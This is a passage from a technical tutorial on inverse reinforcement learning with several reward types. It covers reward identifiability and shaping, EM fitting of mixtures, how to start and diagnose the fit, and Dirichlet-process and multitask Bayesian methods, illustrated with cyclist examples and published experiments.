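Suppose the analyst now knows one type's policy exactly. Soft-optimal choice can be written as $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma\}$. Taking logarithms and replacing $Q$ with its definition gives

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

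The data supply $\pi$ and $p$ but not $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that $V$ can take any value in each state. Whatever values the analyst picks, a person with the resulting $r$ will follow exactly the observed policy. To check this, we can add the discounted future value to $r$, which gives $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. Since the probabilities sum to one, the smoothed maximum of these values over actions is $V(s)$, as the definition of $V$ requires.

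With 64 states and 4 actions, a reward has 256 entries. The policy has only three independent numbers per state, or 192 in total, which leaves 64 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined. Any two rewards that explain the same policy differ by $\Phi(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change shaping. It moves reward between the present and the future without changing the policy.

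Suppose that a rider who takes the river path today will be fit tomorrow, while one who takes the main road will be unfit. One rider takes the river path 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she is fit that day. Let $g$ be how much more she enjoys the river ride than the road, and $b$ how much more she enjoys a day when she is fit. The log odds that she takes the river path are $g+\beta b$, because the path gives her $g$ now and $b$ tomorrow. With $\beta=0.9$, her behaviour implies only that

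$$g+0.9\,b=\log 4\approx1.39.$$

She may love the river, with $g=1.39$ and $b=0$, or she may dislike the ride and do it for the exercise, with $g=-0.41$ and $b=2$. No amount of data from these rides can distinguish the two explanations. Many methods for fitting types write the reward as a weighted sum of features. This often reduces the ambiguity, but it does not help here because $g$ and $b$ are already weights on two features.

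Differences in patience cause a similar problem. The reward formula works for any discount factor, so two types who differ only in how much they care about the future look just like two equally patient types with different rewards.

One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment then identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions have varied enough consequences. For the rider, the assumption sets $g$ to zero and gives $b=1.54$. This answer is unique but wrong for both the river lover and the exerciser.

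### One reward in different environments

The ambiguity disappears if the analyst can change how much the future matters. With a discount factor of 0.5, the log odds become $g+0.5b$. The river lover still takes the path 80 per cent of the time, but the exerciser takes it only 64 per cent of the time. The two discount factors give two equations, which the analyst can solve for $g$ and $b$.

A change in the dynamics also separates the two riders. If a new path made riders fit only half the time, the exerciser would take it 62 per cent of the time and the river lover 80 per cent. Cao and colleagues also show that a known end date can identify a reward that stays the same over time. On the exerciser's last morning before she moves away, fitness tomorrow is worth nothing to her, and she takes the river path only 40 per cent of the time.

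In general, the analyst writes the formula for the reward once for each environment and sets the two expressions equal:

$$(I-\beta_1P_a^1)V_1-(I-\beta_2P_a^2)V_2=\sigma\big(\log\pi^2_a-\log\pi^1_a\big)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

$P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ are the transition matrices for action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the unknown values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these equations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix multiplying the unknowns has rank $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This is one short of full rank because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*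 (2022) states the same requirement in terms of shaping: identification fails if some non-trivial shaping of the reward is consistent with both environments.

The rank condition is often easy to meet. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. But two environments can meet the condition and still be too similar to give accurate estimates. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the rider's two log odds shifts the estimate of $b$ by 0.25 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 2 when they are 0.9 and 0.85.

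Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem that includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather. A rider may enjoy sunny days more than wet ones, but because she cannot change the weather, the extra enjoyment never affects what she does. This limitation matters less when the analyst wants only to predict behaviour under new conditions, as is often the case.

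Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward in a grid where wind pushes the agent around, but demonstrations from four experts in different winds were enough to predict the best policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The reward they inferred still predicted the firm's behaviour in a more volatile market. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, they recovered the weights exactly.

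### When both the rewards and the environments vary

Rolland and colleagues' results apply to experts who share the same reward but act in different environments. A population of types usually has different rewards in the same environment. In that case, adding more people does not reduce the ambiguity, because each new type adds its own free value for every state.

If both vary, the analyst can combine the two steps. Suppose she observes the same people before and after the city opens the new path, and their rewards stay the same. She groups them by their behaviour in both periods and solves the equations separately for each group. The rank condition depends only on the environments and discount factors, so when the types share a discount factor, one pair of environments that satisfies the condition identifies every type's reward. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert who adapts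 to a changing environment provides the information their results need. A log that spans a road closure may therefore be more informative about rewards than a much longer one from a year without such a change.

The change can also reveal types that could not be told apart before. On the original path, river lovers and exercisers both take the river 80 per cent of the time, so any mixture model will put them in one type. On the new path they behave differently, so a mixture model can separate them.

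If the two datasets contain different people, the analyst must also assume that both places contain the same types, and work out which group in one dataset corresponds to which group in the other. A wrong pairing often leaves the equations with no solution, which reveals the mistake. But in the river example, every pairing gives a solution for $g$ and $b$, so this check can't detect a wrong one.

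### Comparing fitted types

Shaping can mislead an analyst who fits a reward to each person and then clusters the rewards. She might estimate $g=1.39$ and $b=0$ for one rider and $g=-0.41$ and $b=2$ for another, and put them in different clusters even though they behave identically. If she added a penalty on large weights, which analysts often use to stabilize estimates, she would estimate the same reward for both riders, with $g\approx0.77$ and $b\approx0.69$, which describes neither the river lover nor the exerciser.

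The mixture likelihood avoids the first mistake because it depends on rewards only through policies, so shaping a type's reward doesn't change anyone's probability of belonging to each type. But two fitted types with very different reward weights may still be duplicates, so the analyst should compare their action probabilities in the states people visit, or use a distance between rewards that ignores shaping.

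Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose a distance between the true set of types and the fitted set. When a true type is paired with a fitted one, the loss is the value, judged by the true reward, that a person would lose by following the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. The distance is the smallest average loss over all pairings, with types split where the shares do not match. For example, if two true types have equal shares and the fitted shares are 60 and 40 per cent, a tenth of the population must be paired with the wrong type. The distance is zero exactly when the types can be paired so that both members of each pair have the same optimal policies.

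The measure requires the true rewards, so it is useful mainly in simulations. It also compares optimal policies instead of soft-optimal ones, so it misses differences in how consistently people choose. Finally, it compares rewards in only one environment, so it would treat the river lover and the exerciser as the same type, although the exerciser would prefer the road if the path no longer improved fitness. An analyst who plans to use the rewards under new conditions should compare the types' policies under those conditions as well.

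### Demonstrators who make mistakes

These identification results assume that people choose soft-optimally and understand their environment. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to other models of noisy choice, but not to people with mistaken beliefs. If a rider wrongly thinks that the river path is flooded, her fitted reward will make her seem to dislike the river. Several riders who share this belief may then appear to be a separate type. Rolland and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

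Recent work uses outside evidence about the quality of each demonstration. Islam added imperfect demonstrations to his method for rewards that change over time. Without a quality ranking, these made the learned policies worse, but ranking them let the method use them and gave consistent gains on data from other semesters. A further version gives each decision its own weight and also learns from records of failure. It outperformed the earlier method on three healthcare datasets and one from a tutoring system. These comparisons evaluate the learned policies, so they do not show whether the rewards are correct.

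Ranking also requires a measure of success that applies to everyone, such as a test score or a patient's recovery. The river lover and the exerciser share no such measure. If the analyst ranked their rides by fitness gained, she would be judging both by the exerciser's reward.

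## How to fit a known number of reward types to demonstrations

Even when unlimited data would identify the types, an analyst has to estimate them from the data she has. She could run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning once per type if she knew each demonstrator's type, and she could infer each demonstrator's probable type if she knew the types' rewards. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two easier problems. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) first applied EM to inverse reinforcement learning, and several later methods build on its version.

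### One round of EM

The analyst fixes the number of types $K$ and assumes that type $k$ has a reward with parameters $\theta_k$, such as weights on minutes and lorries. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Start.** Choose a share $w_k$ and reward parameters $\theta_k$ for each type, and solve the planning problem for each reward to get its soft-optimal policy $\pi_k$.
2. **Compute responsibilities.** For each person $i$ and type $k$, calculate
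$$\rho_{ik}=\frac{w_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_{j}w_j\prod_t\pi_j(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$
3. **Update the shares.** Set each share to the average responsibility over the $N$ people, $w_k=\frac1N\sum_i\rho_{ik}$.
4. **Refit the rewards.** For each type, run inverse reinforcement learning on everyone's choices, weighting each person by her responsibility:
$$\theta_k=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\rho_{ik}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$
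5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

As before, the shared transition probabilities cancel in step 2. If several demonstrations are known to come from one person, the product should run over all of them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead give each demonstration its own type, which suits a driver who is cautious one day and in a hurry the next.

EM works because of an inequality. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability of person $i$'s choices under type $k$. For any positive weights $\rho_{ik}$ that sum to one over the types,

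$$\log\sum_k w_kP_{ik}\ \ge\ \sum_k\rho_{ik}\log\frac{w_kP_{ik}}{\rho_{ik}},$$

since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when the weights are the responsibilities. Step 2 therefore closes the gap, and steps 3 and 4 raise the right-hand side, which pushes the likelihood up with it. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is only better than its close neighbours.

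### Short and long histories

Suppose again that one type of rider turns left with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3. If a rider turned left seven times in ten, her choices have probability $0.8^7\times0.2^3\approx0.00168$ under the first type and $0.3^7\times0.7^3\approx0.000075$ under the second. With equal shares, her responsibility for the first type is 0.957. If a rider turned left once in two choices, the probabilities are 0.16 and 0.21, so her responsibility for the first type is 0.432.

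| Left turns | Odds of the first type from the choices alone | Responsibility if its share is 50% | Responsibility if its share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.76 | 0.432 | 0.078 |
| 7 of 10 | 22.4 | 0.957 | 0.713 |
| 14 of 20 | 500 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

When a rider's history is short, the responsibility depends mostly on the estimated shares, so 0.078 mainly reflects the population rather than this rider.

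Suppose the dataset contains only the rider who turned left seven times in ten and the rider who turned left once in two. The first type's new share is the average of their weights, 0.957 and 0.432, or 0.695. If the type's reward can produce any left-turn probability, the refit matches the weighted frequency of left turns, $(0.957\times7+0.432\times1)/(0.957\times10+0.432\times2)\approx0.68$. The longer record has more influence because it contains more choices and has a larger weight.

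Responsibilities also let an analyst use the fitted types for someone new. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the new person's responsibilities from her first few choices, average the types' rewards using these as weights, and plan for the averaged reward. Because expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this gives the fixed policy with the highest expected reward given what the analyst knows. When the responsibilities are close to even, that policy may be a compromise that suits neither type, and a system that could observe more first would often do better.

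They tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. One person drove in four styles, either avoiding or hitting other cars and either avoiding or tolerating the verge. The researchers fitted six types, then evaluated the method on new driving in the style that avoided cars but tolerated the verge. EM gave a better policy than either learning from the new driving alone or pooling all the driving as if it came from one expert. The experiment shows that the method can work when types are obvious, but it tested only one style, and the four styles were far more distinct than those of ordinary motorists.

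### What the refit costs

Step 2 only looks up probabilities, so almost all the computation is in step 4, where changing a reward changes the best plan in every state. In the maximum-likelihood version, each gradient step recomputes the action values, converts them to choice probabilities, and adjusts the reward to make the weighted choices more probable. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 100 sweeps of value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value using the values of the states that can follow it.

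The maximum-entropy version has a simpler gradient when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\phi(\tau_i)$ be the total of each feature over person $i$'s demonstration. As Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, derive, the gradient for type $k$ is the difference between observed and predicted features, weighted by responsibility:

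$$\nabla_{\theta_k}=\sum_i\rho_{ik}\,\big(\phi(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}[\phi(\tau)]\big).$$

If the riders in a type pass eight lorries per ride on average and the current reward predicts ten, the gradient lowers the weight on lorries. Each step requires a new plan and a forward pass through the states to update the predicted totals, while the observed totals stay fixed during the refit. At the solution, each type's model reproduces the average features of its members.

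Ten rounds with five types and 50 gradient steps per refit require solving 2,500 planning problems, and 20 random starts raise the total to 50,000. Shorter refits reduce this number, and they are allowed because the inequality requires each refit only to improve the reward, not to find the best one. Rajasekaran and colleagues take a single gradient step per type in each round, and Snoswell and colleagues stop each refit after 50 evaluations of the objective. Short refits may need more rounds, and a step that is too large can lower the likelihood, so the analyst should check that the likelihood rises.

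Another option is to fit a policy for each type first, then solve for one reward per type after EM has converged. With a short list of states, the refit is just a weighted count of how often members chose each action in each state, which needs no planning. But separate counts lose the link that a reward makes between behaviour in different states, so a rider's dislike of lorries at one junction would no longer help to predict her choice at the next.

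### Where to start

EM needs a different starting reward for each type. If every type starts with the pooled reward, each person's responsibilities equal the type shares, so every refit weights all people equally and the types stay identical. Random starting rewards avoid this problem but often lead to poor solutions.

Snoswell and colleagues propose LiMIIRL, an alternative that takes little computation. It adds up the features of each demonstration and groups the totals with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that needs no planning. It then sets each type's starting reward to either the group's average features or the result of one round of inverse reinforcement learning on the group. Cyclists who take the main road and those who take the river path have very different totals of minutes and lorries, so k-means would separate them at once.

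They tested this on grids with lanes of three materials, such as water and grass. Each simulated demonstrator had to cross the grid and strongly preferred one material. The researchers generated 100 random grids, with 100 demonstrations on each, and gave every method the correct number of types. The last column shows the distance described in the previous section, which is based on the value lost when each true type is paired with a fitted type.

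| Starting rewards | EM rounds | Seconds | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Clustering error (0 is perfect) | Value-loss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Average features of each group | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Reward fitted to each group | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True types supplied | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clustering did about as well as knowing the true types and cut the running time by at least three-quarters. The likelihoods differ less clearly. The random starts' average of 20.05 is within the margin of error of 19.65, though their clustering error is four times as large. So a fit can predict held-out demonstrations almost as well as the best one and still describe the types badly.

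Snoswell and colleagues also prove that their starting point is nearly stable when the groups are well separated, meaning that the next round hardly changes the responsibilities. This does not guarantee a good solution, since a bad local solution is also stable. Real data can violate the separation condition. In 1,000 taxi trips from Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments, starting from average features took slightly more rounds than starting at random, though starting from fitted rewards reduced the time from 198 to 68 minutes. Feature totals on a road network depend heavily on where a trip begins and ends, so k-means may group trips by destination instead of by taste.

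The analyst should use random starts as well as the clustering start. If one random start in five reaches the best solution, ten starts have an 89 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, and 20 have a 99 per cent chance. She keeps the run with the highest likelihood and compares it with any others that are close in likelihood.

### Soft or hard assignment

The procedure above is soft, so a rider with a responsibility of 0.432 for one type has all her choices weighted by 0.432 when that type is refitted and by 0.568 when the other is. Hard assignment is simpler. It puts each person wholly in her most probable type before each refit, so each type is refitted only to its own members' choices.

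Hard assignment exaggerates the differences between types when histories are short. Suppose unlimited riders make three choices each, and half turn left with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the analyst starts the fit from the correct values. Hard assignment places everyone with two or three left turns in the first type. The refit then gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.20 and shares of 56 and 44 per cent, and further rounds don't change them. Soft assignment keeps the correct values. After 20 choices each, the two methods would give nearly the same result, because few riders' types would be in doubt.

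Snoswell and colleagues compared hard and soft clusters only as starting groups, and found that hard ones worked better. Soft ones did especially badly when some types were much rarer than others. An analyst can start with hard clusters and use soft responsibilities in every later round.

### Linear or neural rewards

A linear reward lets an analyst fit many types to modest data. But it can't represent a taste that depends on a combination of features unless the analyst adds that combination as a feature. If the combination is missing, EM may use several types to approximate that one taste.

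Neural rewards remove this limit but need much more data. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) splits the network in two. A base network shared by all types turns a state's raw features into a few learned ones, and a small separate network for each type turns those into a reward. Everyone's demonstrations train the base, and each person's demonstrations also train the type-specific networks in proportion to her responsibilities. A rare type can then use features learned partly from the common types' demonstrations. But the base may learn mainly the features that matter to the common types and leave out one that matters only to the rare type.

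Comparisons between responses fit into the same loop, with the Bradley–Terry formula in place of planning.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type can only raise the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so the analyst needs another criterion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\log L+d\log N,\qquad d=Km+(K-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of reward weights per type, and lower values are better. $N$ should count people, or whatever units the model treats as independent, instead of single choices. For the Porto taxis, with 24 features and 1,000 trips, each extra type adds 25 parameters and must raise the log-likelihood by about 86. That is less than 0.09 per trip, when a typical trip has a log-likelihood of about −305. Even a small flaw in the one-reward model could justify an extra type on this criterion. With a neural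 reward of 10,000 parameters per type, by contrast, the penalty would be about 34,500 and BIC would almost always choose a single type. The theory behind BIC also relies on conditions that mixtures violate, much like the chi-squared test for one type against two.

Scoring a model on held-out data avoids the need to count parameters, but the analyst must decide whether to hold out whole demonstrators or some of each demonstrator's choices. If she holds out demonstrators, she scores each one's whole record with $\log\sum_kw_kP_{ik}$, using shares and rewards fitted to other people. This tests whether the types occur beyond the sample. If she holds out choices, she computes each demonstrator's responsibilities from that person's earlier choices and uses them to predict the later ones. For the rider with seven lefts in ten, the predicted probability of another left is $0.957\times0.8+0.043\times0.3\approx0.78$,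 compared with 0.55 for a rider with no recorded choices.

Testing on held-out choices from the same riders tends to favour more types, because a type that fits one frequent rider improves predictions for that rider. This is fine for a service with a fixed set of users, but an analyst who wants to describe a population should test on held-out demonstrators. She must also compute the responsibilities without the choices she is predicting. Otherwise, a model with many types can score well because those choices were used to pick the type that fits them.

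The analyst can also test the procedure on simulated data with known types. She generates choices from the fitted mixture, with the same number of people and the same record lengths as in the real data, then runs the whole procedure on them. If it can't recover the known types, she has little reason to trust the ones it found in the real data. Snoswell and colleagues used simulated data to test what happens when the number of types is wrong, fitting one to five types to demonstrations generated from three. Clustering error was lowest at three types, and the value-loss distance stopped improving there. The likelihood showed only a steady trend, so it could not be used to identify three as the right number.

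Their Porto study had no true types to compare with, so they estimated the number at about three by separately clustering feature totals. The fitted types seemed plausible, with 85 to 90 per cent of the weight on a preference for roads with higher speed limits. This is a share of trips, not drivers, because the model assigned types to trips. The researchers compared only different ways of starting a mixture, so the study doesn't show whether three types predicted these trips better than one. Other methods, starting with Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), put a prior on the number of types and estimate it along with the rewards.

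### How a bad fit looks

**A duplicated type** has the same policy as another type, even if shaping makes its reward weights look different. An analyst can detect duplicates from the responsibilities, because if two types have identical policies, the ratio of each person's responsibilities for them equals the ratio of the types' shares. In their first test of EM, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted five types to 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five paths came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. EM found two distinct policies and three copies. The copies did not harm prediction, but an analyst who treated the five shares as five different behaviours would have misjudged how common each behaviour was. The analyst can merge the copies, add their shares and run a few more rounds of EM.

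Some paths in that test fitted both experts. One shortest path happened to miss the puddles, and after the first round EM gave it a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided them. An intermediate responsibility like this correctly describes an ambiguous demonstration and does not necessarily mean that a type is missing.

**An empty type** has a share below $1/N$, so its responsibilities add up to less than one person. This usually happens when its starting reward was far from everyone's behaviour. Its reward is meaningless because almost no data constrain it. The analyst can drop the type or restart it from the people the other types explain worst. If it empties again from several starts, the data probably support fewer types.

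**A type that absorbs noise** has a policy close to random and collects people with erratic or very short records. If carelessness is the cause, its reward will be roughly a scaled-down copy of another type's. To check, the analyst can refit the mixture with that reward forced to be an exact scaled-down copy. If held-out predictions barely change, there is no evidence that the type has different preferences. Analysts may still want to keep the type so that careless records don't distort the others, but they shouldn't report it as a group with its own preferences.

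The opposite problem is a tiny type whose members always made the same choice. Its fitted reward grows without limit, because every increase makes those choices slightly more probable. A small penalty on the weights stops the growth, but a few identical choices are still weak evidence for a type.

Comparing restarts can reveal instability that a single run can't. The analyst should match types across runs by their policies, and check how often two people who share a type in one run also share one in another. If runs with nearly equal likelihoods group people differently, the data don't determine who belongs together, even if all the runs predict well.

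### Types of student, and fitting without a simulator

Evidence from outside the model can show whether the types matter. *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied EM to records of students using a probability tutor. Before each problem or step, students decided whether to see a worked example or try it themselves. The researchers first compared several inverse reinforcement learning methods in three simulated environments and chose the maximum-likelihood version because it was the most accurate and fastest. They then added a procedure to select the number of types.

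The study found three groups of students. "Learning-oriented" students spent the most time and improved significantly between the tests before and after the course. "Efficient-oriented" students also improved significantly, in less time. Students in the "no learning" group spent less time than the first group and didn't improve. EM grouped the students by their decisions, so the differences in test results suggest that the groups are useful for teaching, but they are weaker evidence that the students had different rewards. A student in the "no learning" group may have wanted to learn as much as anyone but chosen badly, and inverse reinforcement learning would still give her a reward that favours what she did.

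This approach used 17 discrete features and needed a model of how each decision changed the student's state to plan. Planning is much harder with many continuous features, and a tutor can't safely try out half-learned policies on students. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. It keeps the outer loop of EM but replaces the refit with energy-based distribution matching, which needs neither a transition model nor new interaction. Islam's 2026 dissertation extends the work to hospital records.

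A neural network gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a score $f(s,a)$. The policy is the soft-optimal formula applied to the scores, and the model treats a state as more common when the sum of $\exp f(s,a)$ over its actions is larger. The refit then makes both the observed choices and the observed states probable:

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_f(a\mid s)+\log p_f(s)\big],\qquad p_f(s)\propto\sum_{a}e^{f(s,a)}.$$

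The second term uses information about which states the demonstrators reached, which imitating their choices alone would ignore. The refit therefore tries to match the states as well as the actions, but the responsibilities depend only on the action probabilities, so EM is no longer guaranteed to raise the likelihood in every round. The method also produces a policy for each type, not a reward. To recover rewards, an analyst would still need the transition probabilities and the conditions from the previous section.

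Their data were the 53 tutoring demonstrations mentioned earlier, with over 140 continuous features. The researchers first tested predictions of the students' decisions by cross-validation, then trained on an earlier semester and predicted decisions in a later one. In both tests, the mixture outperformed energy-based matching with a single policy. This is the most informative comparison because it isolates the effect of allowing types. The mixture also beat two reinforcement learning policies trained on 2,716 and 1,819 records, but those policies were designed to improve learning, so there is no particular reason to expect them to predict what students choose.

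The dissertation also has useful evidence from a second field. Islam compares the method with its single-policy version and with direct imitation on three sets of hospital records about preventing septic shock, and concludes that the advantage of using types extends to clinical decisions.

How the students were selected limits what the tutoring types can represent. Islam chose demonstrations with good learning outcomes, so a group like Yang and colleagues' "no learning" students had little chance to appear. The sample is also small. With 53 students and only two types, each neural policy has an average of 27 records or fewer to learn from. An analyst with so little data would have good reason to check whether the same students stay together across restarts before naming the groups.

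## How to fit types when their number is unknown

EM needs the number of types in advance, so an analyst who doesn't know it has to fit mixtures with different numbers of types and compare them. Nonparametric Bayesian methods give the number a prior distribution and estimate it together with the rewards and the membership of each type. In tests they usually come close to the true number, and they avoid some of EM's bad solutions. But their standard prior favours small extra types, and more data does not fix this, so the estimated number of types is less reliable than the estimates of the large types.

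### The seating rule

The usual prior is the Dirichlet process, which randomly divides a population among infinitely many types and draws each type's reward from a base distribution $G_0$, such as a normal distribution for each weight. The first type gets a random fraction of the population, the second a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Each fraction averages $1/(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. With $\alpha=1$, the types' average shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. With $\alpha=5$, the first type has a sixth on average, and many more types have a noticeable share. A finite sample of people contains only some of the types.

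If the analyst averages over the unknown shares, she gets a simple rule called the Chinese restaurant process, in which demonstrators take seats one by one at tables that stand for types. The $n$-th demonstrator chooses as follows:

$$P(\text{join type }k)=\frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{start a new type})=\frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of people already in type $k$. Suppose that 12 cyclists belong to one type and 7 to another, and that $\alpha=1$. The next cyclist joins the larger type with probability 0.60, the smaller with probability 0.35, and starts a new one with probability 0.05. The order of arrival does not affect the probability of the final grouping, so the analyst can treat any demonstrator as the last to arrive.

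The expected number of types among $n$ demonstrators is the sum of their chances of starting a new one, $\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\alpha/(\alpha+i)$:

| $\alpha$ | 10 demonstrators | 100 demonstrators | 1,000 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 24.4 | 46.7 |

These are expectations before seeing the data. Under the prior, the expected number of types grows slowly but without limit as the sample grows. This assumption is sensible for the species in a forest, but may be wrong for commuters' tastes.

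### Sampling groupings and rewards

Choi and Kim combined this prior with soft-optimal choice. Their method produces a long series of possible groupings, each with a reward for every type, in which more probable groupings appear more often. It works as follows:

1. **Start** with any grouping of the demonstrations and a reward for each type.
2. **Propose a type for one demonstration.** Remove it from its type and draw a type for it with the seating rule, given where all the others sit. If the draw is a new type, draw a reward for that type from $G_0$ and solve the planning problem under it.
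3. **Accept or reject.** Move the demonstration with probability $\min\{1,P(X\mid r^*)/P(X\mid r)\}$, where $X$ is the demonstration, $r$ the reward of its present type and $r^*$ that of the proposed one. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every demonstration.
4. **Update each type's reward.** Let $f(r)$ be the probability of all the members' choices under $r$, times the prior density of $r$. Propose
$$r^*=r+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(r)+\tau\varepsilon,$$
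where $\varepsilon$ is random normal noise and $\tau$ sets the step size. Solve the planning problem under $r^*$, and accept with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\frac{f(r^*)\,g(r^*,r)}{f(r)\,g(r,r^*)}\right\},$$
where $g(x,y)$ is the density of proposing $y$ from $x$.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 many times, discard the early rounds, and keep the rest as samples.

Steps 2 to 4 use the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that in the long run each grouping appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The earlier rider who turned left seven times in ten made choices that were 22.4 times as probable under the type with a left-turn probability of 0.8 as under the type with 0.3. The sampler always accepts a proposal to move her to the first type, and accepts the reverse move about once in 22 proposals. Because it sometimes accepts worse groupings, it can leave a poor solution where EM would stop. The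 gradient in step 4 pushes proposals towards better rewards, so the method never has to complete an inverse reinforcement learning fit.

The samples also show how uncertain the grouping is, since the analyst can report how often there were three types or how often two riders shared one. Under the seating rule, a new demonstrator has probability $\alpha/(\alpha+M)$ of having a reward that none of the $M$ earlier demonstrations had, which is about 2 per cent with 50 demonstrations and $\alpha=1$. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead average the rewards of the existing types, which does not allow for a new demonstrator of a different type.

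Choi and Kim tested the sampler on a simulated three-lane highway with three drivers. Two drove fast, one in the left lane and one in the right, and avoided collisions. The third drove slowly and sought collisions. Each gave three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table shows averages over ten datasets, including the value a driver would lose by planning with the estimated reward.

| Method | Value lost | Types found | Value lost for a new demonstration |
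|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each demonstration | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 types | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 types | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had exactly the right number of types, because it often merged two drivers and didn't separate them again. With six types it could recover, and it found the right number about as often as the sampler did. Its average loss of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57, so it isn't clearly different from the sampler's 0.36. Much of the sampler's advantage may therefore come from avoiding bad local solutions. Initializing EM by clustering, as Snoswell and colleagues proposed nine years later, might have given it some of the same benefit.

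In a harder test, four people with different styles played the video game Mario Bros three times each. EM, set to four or eight types and restarted 100 times, used only three types and mixed up the players. The sampler found five types, one more than the number of players. It put one of the coin collector's games with the expert's, and it split the three games of the player who liked killing enemies between two types, one of which contained a single game. These two types had the same weight on killing enemies but differed in how strongly they penalized coins.

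Choi and Kim report that their sampler converged in much less time than EM, which solved a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every type in every round. Snoswell and colleagues instead consider EM more practical to compute. Both can be right, since EM needs far less computation when its refits are short and it starts from a good clustering.

### A separate reward for each demonstrator

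A model can also share information between people without grouping them into types. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward and assumes that all the rewards come from one population distribution, which the analyst also estimates. People's rewards can all differ, but each person's data help to estimate everyone else's.

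Suppose cyclists' dislike of lorries has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the estimate from one rider's log is 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate for her is 1.5, halfway between the population mean and the estimate from her log. If a longer log still gave 2, her best estimate would move towards 2. A model of types would instead give her the reward of the type that fits her best, or an average of the types' rewards if the fit is unclear.

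One of the two versions Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose puts a prior on rewards and on how consistently each person chooses. Its simplest algorithm draws populations from the prior, then draws a reward for each demonstrator from each population, and weights each draw by the probability of all the demonstrations together under that draw. With many demonstrators, almost every draw will fit someone badly, so nearly all the weight may fall on a few draws. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also suggest Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which may be more efficient.

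The other version avoids assuming soft-optimal choice, which they consider hard to justify. The analyst first estimates the person's policy from the demonstration, then computes how much value that policy would lose under each candidate reward. A prior on this loss, for example one that falls exponentially, makes a reward more plausible when the observed policy is nearly optimal for it. If the list of candidate rewards is finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most

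$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{N}}\Big(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln N}\Big)$$

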